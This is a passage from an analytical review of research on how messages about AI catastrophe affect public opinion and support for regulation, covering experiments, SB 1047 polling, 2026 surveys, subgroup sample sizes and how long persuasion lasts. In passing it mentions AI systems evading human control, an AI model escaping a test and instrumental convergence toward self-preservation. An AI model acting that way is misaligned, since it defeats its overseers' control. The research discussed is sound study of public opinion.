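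Trippenbach and colleagues see little strong evidence that the many warnings from authority figures since ChatGPT's release have raised public interest, and some campaign groups now pay online video makers to reach people. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science program SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Viewers might trust the warning more because they already trust the program and know its presenter, or they might discount it when they learn that a campaign group paid for the episode. The view count doesn't show which happened, but ControlAI could test this by randomly assigning viewers to see the episode with or without the sponsor's name.

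## From worry to support for regulation

People may believe a warning without changing their views on government. They can fear an AI catastrophe but oppose a new regulator because they expect it to be useless. People who find the scenario absurd can still want safety tests, and participants in the Engagious focus groups backed safety rules whether or not they feared catastrophe. To find out whether worry leads to support for regulation, researchers have to measure both in the same people.

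### Fear, hope and a mixture

Johanna Roniger did this in an experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, borrowing policy questions from Rethink Priorities' 2023 polls. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fear article covered only these dangers, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Because all three articles described catastrophe, the experiment compares ways of presenting the same danger and doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning extinction.

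The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The share choosing 1 was a third as large among fear-article readers as in the control group. Assuming equal groups of about 300 people, the 95% interval for the seven-point difference in the share choosing 7 is roughly 3 to 11 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

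Participants also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. The hope article produced the highest average, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. That doesn't mean they worked equally well. With 300 readers per article, the smallest difference that a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting is

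(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / 300) ≈ 0.23

in d. The hope article could have a real advantage of half that size, and this experiment would probably miss it.

The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on certain kinds of AI development. Older people and women were also more likely to support the pause. The hope article gave its readers an argument against a pause, because stopping seems less urgent if researchers are already making progress on safety. Readers could accept that argument without feeling hopeful, so the result doesn't establish that frightened people want to stop AI while hopeful people want to regulate it.

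Finally, Roniger asked whether participants intended to look for more information about AI's risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. The fear and hope articles both strengthened these intentions, though the effects were fairly small.

### Did fear change their minds?

Roniger proposes that the articles affected these attitudes through three mediators: fear, the article's credibility, and the belief that regulation would work. On this account, the fear article raised perceived risk mainly by frightening people, but the effect was smaller because they also found it less credible. Frightened people were more likely to support a regulator. Support for a regulator was at least as high among readers of the hope article, because they thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more believable. Fear increased support for the pause, while hope reduced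 it.

Worry alone can't explain support for regulation, since Roniger notes that Republicans saw more risk from AI but supported regulating it less. The belief that regulation works would help explain this pattern. But the experiment doesn't establish that any of the three mediators caused the change, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles, not the mediators.

Two people can read the same article and differ in how frightened they are for reasons unrelated to the article. Someone who distrusts technology companies, for example, may be both quicker to feel afraid and more supportive of a regulator. Fear and support would then be correlated even if fear had no effect on support. Support may also be a cause rather than an effect. Someone who already wants a regulator has a reason to say that it would work, since few people like to admit to supporting a useless agency.

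Roniger also used only one article per emotion. Roniger wrote all three to keep them comparable, but acknowledges that they differ in more than emotion. For example, one may have had a clearer example or a duller opening. Trippenbach and colleagues used only three messages to represent each theme, and here a single article represents all frightening writing about AI. Roniger asked readers about their emotions partly to separate emotion from everything else in the articles. That helps less than it seems to, because a reader's fear is a response to the whole article, including its examples and opening.

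A better experiment would vary the danger and the remedy separately. Participants would read either a frightening or a mild account of the danger, and half of each group would also read about a rule that could reduce it. Several writers would produce each version. If the passage about the rule raised support for a regulator after both accounts, it would be hard to attribute the rise to fear.

Law and colleagues came close to testing the remedy on its own. Some people read that present efforts would probably work, and they supported legal reform more than people who read that those efforts probably wouldn't. The experiment wasn't about AI, but it gives better evidence than the dissertation does that people support rules they expect to work.

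Roniger's dissertation was a first study of this kind, with only one summer to write it. Roniger says it tested too many things without robust hypotheses and that choosing the statistical analyses was hard. The rise in support for a regulator is probably the most reliable policy result, because it relies only on random assignment and appeared with all three articles. But all three comparisons used the same control group, so if that group happened to be unusually skeptical, every article would have looked effective.

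### One bill, four wordings

Participants in an experiment like Roniger's usually hear little from opponents of regulation before they answer, but in a real political fight opponents also get to describe the bill. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, gives some idea of how much that matters. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. According to The American Prospect, it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model.

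David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) used the most favorable wording. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill and commissioned the survey in May. The 800 likely voters learned that companies would have to test for dangers such as an AI system shutting down the power grid or helping to create biological weapons. They heard no objections, and 77% supported the proposal, rising to 82% after they heard more about its main provisions.

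The AI Policy Institute's September survey of 1,018 likely voters, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, probably had the fairest wording. The institute advocates oversight of AI, and after criticism of its earlier polls it wrote the questions with Dean Ball, an economist who opposed the bill. Respondents read that the bill would create a new state board and allow the attorney general to sue developers. They then read that it could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of those surveyed, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

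Ball's involvement seems to have changed the result little. With the institute's own wording from July, in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), support led opposition by 39 points (59% to 20%), compared with 37 points when Ball was involved. The July question already included the opponents' case, though perhaps not as they would have put it. It mentioned red tape and companies leaving California, but also said that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering".

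Opponents of the bill had their own poll. In August, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported the answers of 1,005 likely voters. They first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, then that the bill could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. The question gave no reasons to support the bill. After reading it, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and the rest were neutral.

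| What respondents read | Month in 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers, with no objections | May | 77% | – |
| Both sides, in the institute's own wording | July | 59% | 20% |
| Objections only | August | 28% | 46% |
| Both sides, in wording agreed with an opponent | September | 62% | 25% |

The California Chamber of Commerce, which promoted the August poll, told The American Prospect that the question drew on the bill's text about penalties. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". His criticism was fair regarding startups, since few of them spend $100 million on training a model.

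These were separate polls, not a randomized test. They used different samples and answer options, and the bill and the news about it changed during the summer. But news can't easily explain the August result. The AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* put support at 65% early that month, and another of its polls put it at 70% near the end. Support is unlikely to have fallen to 28% in between and then recovered, so the wording and the preceding question about jobs probably account for most of the gap.

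The effect of adding counterarguments to an otherwise favorable question is harder to estimate. Support was 15 points lower in the joint poll than in the May poll, but those four months could also have contributed. A pollster could settle the matter cheaply by randomly giving some respondents a version with objections and others a version without them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 77% to 62%, each version would need only

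(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.77 × 0.23 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.15² ≈ 145

people. Any of these polls had more than enough respondents for that.

The joint poll also suggests that support for a bill may shrink as a debate goes on. Supporters led by 37 points on the first question. After the same voters considered further arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents, a lead of 26 points. The voters then learned that the supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and that the critics included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. The lead fell to 15 points, with 48% siding with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Among Democrats, the share on the supporters' side went from 68% to 61% to 50%, perhaps because Pelosi is a Democrat and Musk is unpopular with many of them. Some of the decline may come from the change of question, because people can support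 a bill without agreeing with its backers.

All the favorable descriptions of the bill referred to catastrophe, with biological weapons as an example, and none mentioned extinction. Californians could therefore support the bill without accepting that AI might kill everyone, and the polls can't show whether a warning of extinction would have raised or lowered support.

### Support for regulation in 2026

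The most detailed recent survey is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which polled 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11. Respondents chose between pairs of policies. When the options were compulsory safety measures and no regulation, 78% chose the safety measures and 8% chose no regulation. Respondents also preferred safety measures to a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, by 66% to 21%. But when the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban.

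Support for nearly the same ban was thus three times as high when the survey offered no moderate option. This may help explain the difference between two news reports from September. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported large support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many people will accept a ban if they think the alternative is to do nothing, and researchers who offer only a ban when testing messages can mistake that acceptance for enthusiasm.

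The AI Policy Institute says that its central questions included the argument against regulation, but the full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the question behind the 78% result did not. Respondents read that safety measures would help stop AI from evading human control or being used to make bioweapons, but they read nothing about the cost of those measures or the benefits of leaving AI alone. Other questions did give the views of both supporters and opponents, and support on those ranged from 55% for shared international standards to 71% for compulsory safety tests before release.

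The highest figures came from three statements without any counterargument. On the first, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". On the second, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The third combined two claims, that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, and 84% agreed. A person who thought the risk was serious but distrusted Congress had no way to say so. People also tend to agree with pollsters' statements, especially when agreeing has no consequences for them. The gap between these results and the others can't be attributed entirely to the missing counterarguments, because the questions were about different policies.

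In describing its methods, the institute mentions "split-sample experiments", in which random parts of a sample see different wordings. It presents eight questions about federal oversight as evidence that support survives changes of wording. But tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show that 1,006 or 1,007 people answered each question, so essentially everyone answered all eight. The survey therefore didn't randomly assign people to one of these wordings, and someone who had just supported one kind of oversight may have wanted to sound consistent on the next question.

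An independent survey suggests that the institute's wording didn't create the majority. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68% of 1,320 Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure had been 65% in February and March, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence in late September and published the results in October. It defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms people in almost every area, from science to strategy and persuasion. According to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. It is natural to assume that the second belief explains the first. But the overlap between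 the two groups could be as small as

58 + 61 − 100 = 19%

of voters. Even a large overlap wouldn't show that fear of losing control had caused the opposition. Mousicos describes a single questionnaire and no randomly assigned messages, so the study measures what voters thought that month and not what changed their minds.

High support also makes messages harder to test. If 86% of people want an off switch before they read anything, a message can add at most 14 points, and a weak result might reflect that limit. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported making companies disclose their safety test results and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system, so even the less popular policy leaves at most 20 points to gain. A researcher would learn more by asking about a policy that divides people, such as international standards.

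### Votes and priorities

Agreement can shrink when a question involves an actual vote. In the July 2024 poll on SB 1047, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for it. The share who weren't sure rose from 22% on the first question to 38% on the second, while just 15% wanted a vote against. When asked whether a representative's support for the bill would affect their own vote, 47% said it would make no difference, 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said less likely.

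Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large AI systems and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were based in California (Fortune, 2024). A politician in his position has to weigh voters who mildly favor a bill against companies that care about it intensely. The polls measured how many people supported and opposed the bill, but they were of very little use in predicting how many would remember the veto at the next election.

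National politicians seem to have made a similar calculation two years later. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* that neither party was willing to take advantage of widespread mistrust of AI companies before the midterms. President Trump met AI leaders at a summit that month, but no federal AI law had followed by the end of October, according to Mousicos.

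Low salience, which Jain also found, is a likely reason. Gizmodo reported on a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen the most over the previous year. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect that without planning to vote differently themselves.

Salience can rise quickly once a danger becomes real. Jain compares AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022. Polls had shown that ending Roe was unpopular, but they were little help in predicting how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI follows that pattern, today's low salience is a poor guide to how voters would react after a disaster. But a rise in salience after a disaster would come too late for campaigners who want rules in place beforehand.

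Message tests could measure political support more realistically by making people give up something they value for it. Syropoulos and colleagues took a small step in that direction with donations. For regulation, a researcher could randomly assign people to read an extinction message, a message about jobs or no message, and then ask them to choose between two candidates. One would support strict AI rules but hold a position on taxes that the participant disliked, and the other would oppose the rules but share the participant's view on taxes. If a message raised support for AI rules without changing any of these choices, politicians would probably not worry about losing votes over the issue.

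## Which audiences respond to which message

There is little evidence for tailoring messages to different groups of voters, for example by talking to students about extinction and to their grandparents about children. Extinction warnings ranked at or near the bottom in most of the American groups that Trippenbach and colleagues compared. Newcomers to the subject became much more alarmed at the Harvard event, but there were only about 15 of them, and all had chosen to attend.

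### Rankings by age, sex and vote

Trippenbach and colleagues compared their MaxDiff results by age, sex, parenthood and 2024 vote. The table gives the patterns they describe.

| Group | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Strongest response to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | More attentive to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over, with adult children | Strongest engagement with children and jobs |
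| Women | Stronger response to children than average |
| People without children | Children came second |
| Trump voters and the oldest participants | Strongest response to weapons of mass destruction |

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. The abstract says it came last in every group, but the youngest adults are an exception and probably not the only one. The researchers also say that jobs and children beat abstract themes in every group. This fits the result for people aged 25 to 34 only if they liked the inequality messages more than other age groups did but did not rank inequality first.

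Extinction warnings ranked fourth among the youngest adults, but this doesn't show that the warnings persuade them more than they persuade older adults. MaxDiff scores are only relative, so a group that found all 18 messages persuasive could have the same scores as one that found none of them persuasive. Young adults may care less about some other theme, which would move extinction up their ranking.

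The group was also small. If 18- to 24-year-olds made up about 12% of the sample, roughly their share of American adults, there were only about 130 of them. Chance could then shift a theme's score by about 0.04 in either direction, nearly three times as much as in the full sample. Themes with similar scores could easily rank in a different order in a second survey.

The parties may differ less than the weapons result suggests. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, and views differed more by age. These figures include people who see only some risk, so the parties could still differ in how many people are very worried. In dial tests by Engagious, one script worked with both liberal and conservative men and women, although conservatives had doubted an earlier script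 that relied on executives' warnings.

A group's existing opinions don't show how much a message will change those opinions. In Roniger's experiment, for example, women and older people were more likely to support a pause, but they may have felt that way before reading anything.

### Why subgroup differences need larger samples

To show that a message affects women more than men, a researcher has to estimate its effect on each sex and compare the two estimates, both of which contain chance errors. Suppose a message raises support for regulation from 50% to 60% among women and from 50% to 56% among men. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 8 points. A study with about 1,210 people, half of them in a control group, would have an 80% chance of detecting that average effect.

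The difference between the sexes is only 4 points. To have the same chance of detecting that, the researcher needs four groups (women and men, with and without the message), each containing

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 0.04² ≈ 4,830

people. That comes to about 19,300 people, or 16 times as many, which is far more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments combined. The sample has to be four times as large because the difference is half the size of the average effect. It has to be four times larger again because each estimate uses only half of the participants, and comparing two estimates combines their errors.

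Detecting a difference between groups takes an even larger sample when one group is small. If people aged 18 to 24 made up 12% of the sample, a researcher would need about 46,000 participants in total to detect a 4-point difference between them and everyone else. Recruiting extra young people would reduce that number.

A smaller experiment can easily make a message seem to work on only one group. With 1,210 participants, the estimated effect might be 10 points plus or minus 8 for women and 6 points plus or minus 8 for men. Only the effect on women is statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects is 4 points plus or minus 11, so the effect on men could be larger.

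### The groups Seismic wants to mobilize

Trippenbach and colleagues consider two groups the easiest to mobilize, and call them Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. They identified these groups in a separate survey, which Seismic ran in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They did not test the 18 messages on either group.

Participants in the five-country survey placed themselves on 15 scales between opposing statements. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together into a few scores, then used a statistical model to sort people with similar scores into 20 groups. They singled out five groups whose members were unusually likely to take civic action and also either worried about some aspect of AI or saw their own jobs as exposed to it.

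Tech-Positive Urbanites mostly have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. In focus groups they connected this with a broader loss of control, and one participant complained that rich people and "tech bros" see only dollar signs. They may take a warning about humans losing control of AI to be about billionaires having control.

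World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people, are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and follow the news on traditional television. They worry more than average about climate change, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war. Sixty percent say there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any group.

The World Guardians are almost twice as likely as other people to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, though they feel fairly safe in their own jobs. That makes them a natural audience for a message about humanity's long-term potential, but they may be thinking of their grandchildren's lives rather than the loss of every later generation. If so, they may respond to a warning about their grandchildren but care little about humanity's distant future.

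The researchers could have asked participants in the October message test the same 15 questions and assigned them to the 20 groups. But with 1,063 participants, the groups would have averaged about 53 people each, too few to learn much about which messages each group preferred.

The way the researchers chose these groups also limits what we can predict from their activism. Someone who signs most petitions may sign one about AI whichever message comes with it, so a campaign could reach many World Guardians and change very little. In the press release for *On the Razor's Edge*, its report on the survey, Seismic Foundation predicts that a single AI scandal involving children, elections or relationships could cause a surge of activism, most likely among the five groups. A researcher could test this by identifying the groups' members before a scandal and questioning them again afterwards.

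### Older people and the far future

Some evidence suggests that older people give less weight to the distant future. Rethink Priorities surveyed 502 people in Britain for SoGive, a charity evaluator. Participants made a series of choices between saving one person today and saving one, two, 1,000 or a million people who would exist 500 years from now.

SoGive classed 91 participants (18%) as "presentdayist" because they preferred saving one person today to saving 1,000 in the future and answered the other questions consistently. The share rose with age to 35% among people aged 55 to 64, then started to fall. If that age group were no different from the whole sample, a share that high would occur by chance about once in 1,000 surveys. SoGive singled out the group after seeing the results, but the finding would remain significant after correcting for the number of age groups.

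The decline after 64 counts against the simple explanation that people lose interest in the future as death approaches. People aged 55 to 64 may have grown up with different values from other generations, or older people may become less selfish once they have little left to gain. Some participants may also have doubted that anyone can reliably save a life 500 years from now, although they were asked only which result would be morally better.

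Age made less difference when the survey asked about values directly. Rethink Priorities found that older people agreed somewhat more that helping people in need now should come first, but the correlation was weak (0.17), with age accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers. Age was not significantly correlated with agreement that future generations matter as much as people alive today. Many people agreed with both statements, even though they seem to conflict.

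These results give campaigners a reason to suspect that a message about humanity's distant future would do worse with people in their late fifties than with students. But the survey didn't mention AI or test any messages. Participants had to choose between present and future people, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would protect both. A message may also change students' minds less than their parents' if the students already care about the future.

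The survey is even less useful for predicting how people respond to messages about the next few generations. In SoGive's informal conversations before the survey, people felt closer to a time 100 years away, when their grandchildren might be alive, than to one 500 years away. In the MaxDiff test, Americans over 65 with adult children were among the most receptive to messages about children. The World Guardians are also slightly older than average. An older audience might therefore respond well to messages about "your grandchildren" but badly to messages about "the next million years".

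### Newcomers and experts at Harvard

How much people already know about AI risk may affect their response more than their age or politics. Kestin and Soares looked for differences by prior knowledge at their Harvard event on March 11, 2026. After Soares's talk, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

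The survey was filled in by 129 people before the event and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match 89 people's responses across the two. The question about extinction or severe disempowerment included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised people's answers.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, when each answer is counted as the midpoint of its bracket. This exaggerates the change, because the median could only move by whole brackets. The mean rose much less. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The table groups the audience by how much they said they had already heard about the subject, leaving out one person who had heard nothing.

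| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' estimates most likely stayed the same because they had heard Soares's arguments before and had already taken them into account. Starting near the top of the scale doesn't explain it, since people with different levels of familiarity had given similar estimates before the event. Newcomers' average confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

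The 60% figure represents nine people. Its 95% interval runs from about 36% to 80%, so the true share of similar newcomers who would raise their estimates could be well under half. The evidence that the talk made experts less worried is even weaker, because only two of the ten experts changed their answers. Both lowered their estimates, which would happen one time in four if experts who change their minds were equally likely to go either way. None of the ten raised their estimates, but there would be an 8% chance of that even if experts were as likely to do so as the people who had heard a great deal.

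A control group would have been especially useful for comparing newcomers with experts. Newcomers often have unsettled opinions, so the mood in the room or an hour of thinking about AI might change their views more than experts' views, whatever the speaker says. Random changes of mind can't easily explain the newcomers' results, because such changes should have lowered some estimates as well as raised others. Social pressure could explain the results, though the surveys were anonymous.

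The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have decided that they had known very little beforehand, and people who learned nothing new might have called themselves experts. Such answers would produce part of the pattern in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference.

The audience was far from typical, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since then, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. Newcomers who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are presumably more open to its argument than those who don't. People who disliked the talk may also have left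 before the second survey, which would have made the average change look larger.

### AI researchers, legislators and their staff

The Harvard experts described themselves as experts on arguments about AI risk, but many people who build AI are not experts on those arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, most of them academics. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. In the same survey, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation.

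The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, and Field concludes that communication with experts should start with basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the correlation doesn't show that explaining these ideas to the less worried experts would worry them, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its risks.

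Field also randomly assigned the experts to one of four readings and questioned them before and after. The readings were a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. With about 28 people per reading, comparing two groups' final answers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were very large (a d of about 0.75). Taking the earlier answers into account would help somewhat, but the study is still too small to rank the readings reliably.

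No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned messages about AI catastrophe to legislators, government officials or their staff, but some of these people have answered opinion surveys. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% of congressional aides favored a combination of federal and state AI regulation. Although the aides' average age is 27, results for young adults in general may not apply to them because they read policy arguments for work.

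ControlAI's success with members of the British Parliament is the most encouraging evidence, but some of those politicians may have agreed to a meeting because they were already concerned. Researchers could avoid this problem by sending a letter about extinction to half of all legislators, chosen at random, and a letter about a lesser catastrophe to the rest. They could then count how many in each half publicly supported a safety measure, whether or not they replied to the letter.

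If the experiment included all 535 voting members of the US Congress and about half supported the measure, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points between the letters. With all of the more than 7,000 US state legislators, it would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 3 points. Legislators in the same building might compare letters, though, which would make any difference harder to detect. Sending everyone in a state the same letter would reduce that problem, but would leave only 50 legislatures to assign.

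## How long the effects last

Most message tests about AI measure people's opinions within minutes of the message. A campaign needs those opinions to last until a vote or a legislator's decision, but people may drift back to their old views before then. Public opinion may also change between the test and the campaign. A message tested in 2023 may work differently in late 2026, because people have since heard much more about AI systems getting out of control.

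No published experiment on messages about AI catastrophe appears to have questioned its participants again days or weeks later. The evidence on whether individual changes last therefore comes from experiments on other political subjects.

### Before and after an article or a video

The Existential Risk Observatory ran its first pre-post study in December 2022 with 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten groups of 50. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI and answered again. According to *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

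Some of that 40% would probably have added AI without any article. The first round of questions had asked about extinction caused by AI, so the idea was already in participants' minds when they made their second list.

Videos raised the estimates more than articles did, by 4.8 percentage points on average. But the English-language videos featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so their fame may have mattered as much as the video format.

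The second study, in April 2023, tested seven items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. The table gives the results from the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*.

| Item | Added AI or moved it up | Rise in average extinction estimate | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
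| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | – | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |

The Fox News video raised extinction estimates more than the Fox News article but raised concern less, so it is unclear from this study whether video works better. Longer articles tended to have larger effects. The researchers suggest that trusted outlets persuade people more, since over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But with 50 people per item, even the widest gap in the column, between 52% and 30%, has a margin of error of about 19 points.

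Support for a pause also rose in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. The share who wanted AI labs to stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a ban if the labs didn't act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. Support for the voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items, in which the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus argued for such a pause. Participants heard an expert recommend a policy and then said whether they supported it, so some may have just repeated the recommendation, which they could have done a month later only if they still remembered it.

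The Existential Risk Observatory didn't question anyone a month later. In its first summary, it says that about half of such effects tend to last, a figure it took from earlier research. It had already used the same assumption to estimate the value of its articles in Dutch newspapers.

### Three minutes of reading

In a pilot study, Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

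Wilson asked participants how the text had changed their concern, which is much harder to answer accurately than how concerned they had been beforehand, which he didn't ask. Someone who would have rated their concern at 7 out of 10 both before and after reading may still say "more concerned", because the text brought the subject to mind or because that seems to be the answer the researcher wants. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who had an extra reason to answer favourably. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem at Harvard by asking their audience the same questions before and after the event.

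The pilot also had no control group. If 50% of people who read an unrelated text also said they had become more concerned about AI, the AI risk texts would account for about 29 points of the 79%.

Wilson reports an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f), which measures how much the average answers differed among the four texts. Wilson cites it as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect on concern, but it would be zero if all four had raised concern equally. The differences weren't statistically significant. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but Wilson treats that only as a lead for a larger study.

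### What a second survey adds

In a second wave, researchers question the same people again after a delay, without repeating the message. By then, the argument is no longer fresh in participants' minds, and they have less reason to give the answer they think the researchers want. If the message group still differs from the control group, its members have probably changed their minds to some extent. If the difference has disappeared, the first result may have been a momentary reaction or a real change that wore off.

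The control group also has to answer again, because the news can change everyone's opinion in the meantime. Suppose average concern right after the message is 60 out of 100 in the message group and 50 in the control group. A month later, after an alarming incident, the averages are 62 and 58. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 4, so 40% of it remains, but a researcher who followed only the message group would conclude that it had grown slightly. This could easily have happened in the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face incident came to light between Engagious's two rounds of dial tests.

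Participants in a second wave may remember their first answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Others never come back, and if the message drove away the people it annoyed most, the answers of those who returned would make it look more successful than it was.

### What lasts in political persuasion

In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2017) combined 18 experiments that included follow-up surveys, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. On average, 44% of the original effect remained after about ten days.

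Coppock expected some messages to last longer than others, and explains why with a simple model. A person's answer to a political question is a weighted sum of the considerations that come to mind, for example

0.5 × A + 0.2 × B.

A person's answer about AI regulation might combine worry about jobs (A) and distrust of companies (B). A framing message makes people think harder about a consideration they already had in mind, so the answer becomes 0.8 × A + 0.2 × B. An informative message adds a new consideration (C), such as the fact that an AI model has escaped from a test, and the answer becomes 0.5 × A + 0.2 × B + 0.3 × C. Coppock expected the changed weights to return to their earlier values fairly soon and the new consideration to stay.

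The results broadly fit his predictions. Messages he had expected to fade quickly kept 18% of their effect, those in the middle kept 34%, and those he had expected to last kept 58%. Evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of its effect, while the effect of presenting gun control as a matter of either public safety or individual rights disappeared. Large effects didn't last any better than small ones. Telling people what most economists believe kept only 15% of its effect, which is discouraging for campaigns that rely on saying that many experts are worried.

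In one of the 18 experiments, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) surveyed Americans three times. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, they report giving people one of five real opinion articles or, in the control group, nothing. The articles argued for libertarian policies such as a flat tax and took two to four minutes to read, about as long as Wilson's texts. According to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, 3,571 people took part and the average immediate effect was 0.52 standard deviations. About 52% of it remained after ten days and 50% after thirty, so almost all of the decline over those thirty days happened in the first ten. Of the participants, 84% answered the second survey and 69% the third, and dropping out was not clearly related to which article they had read.

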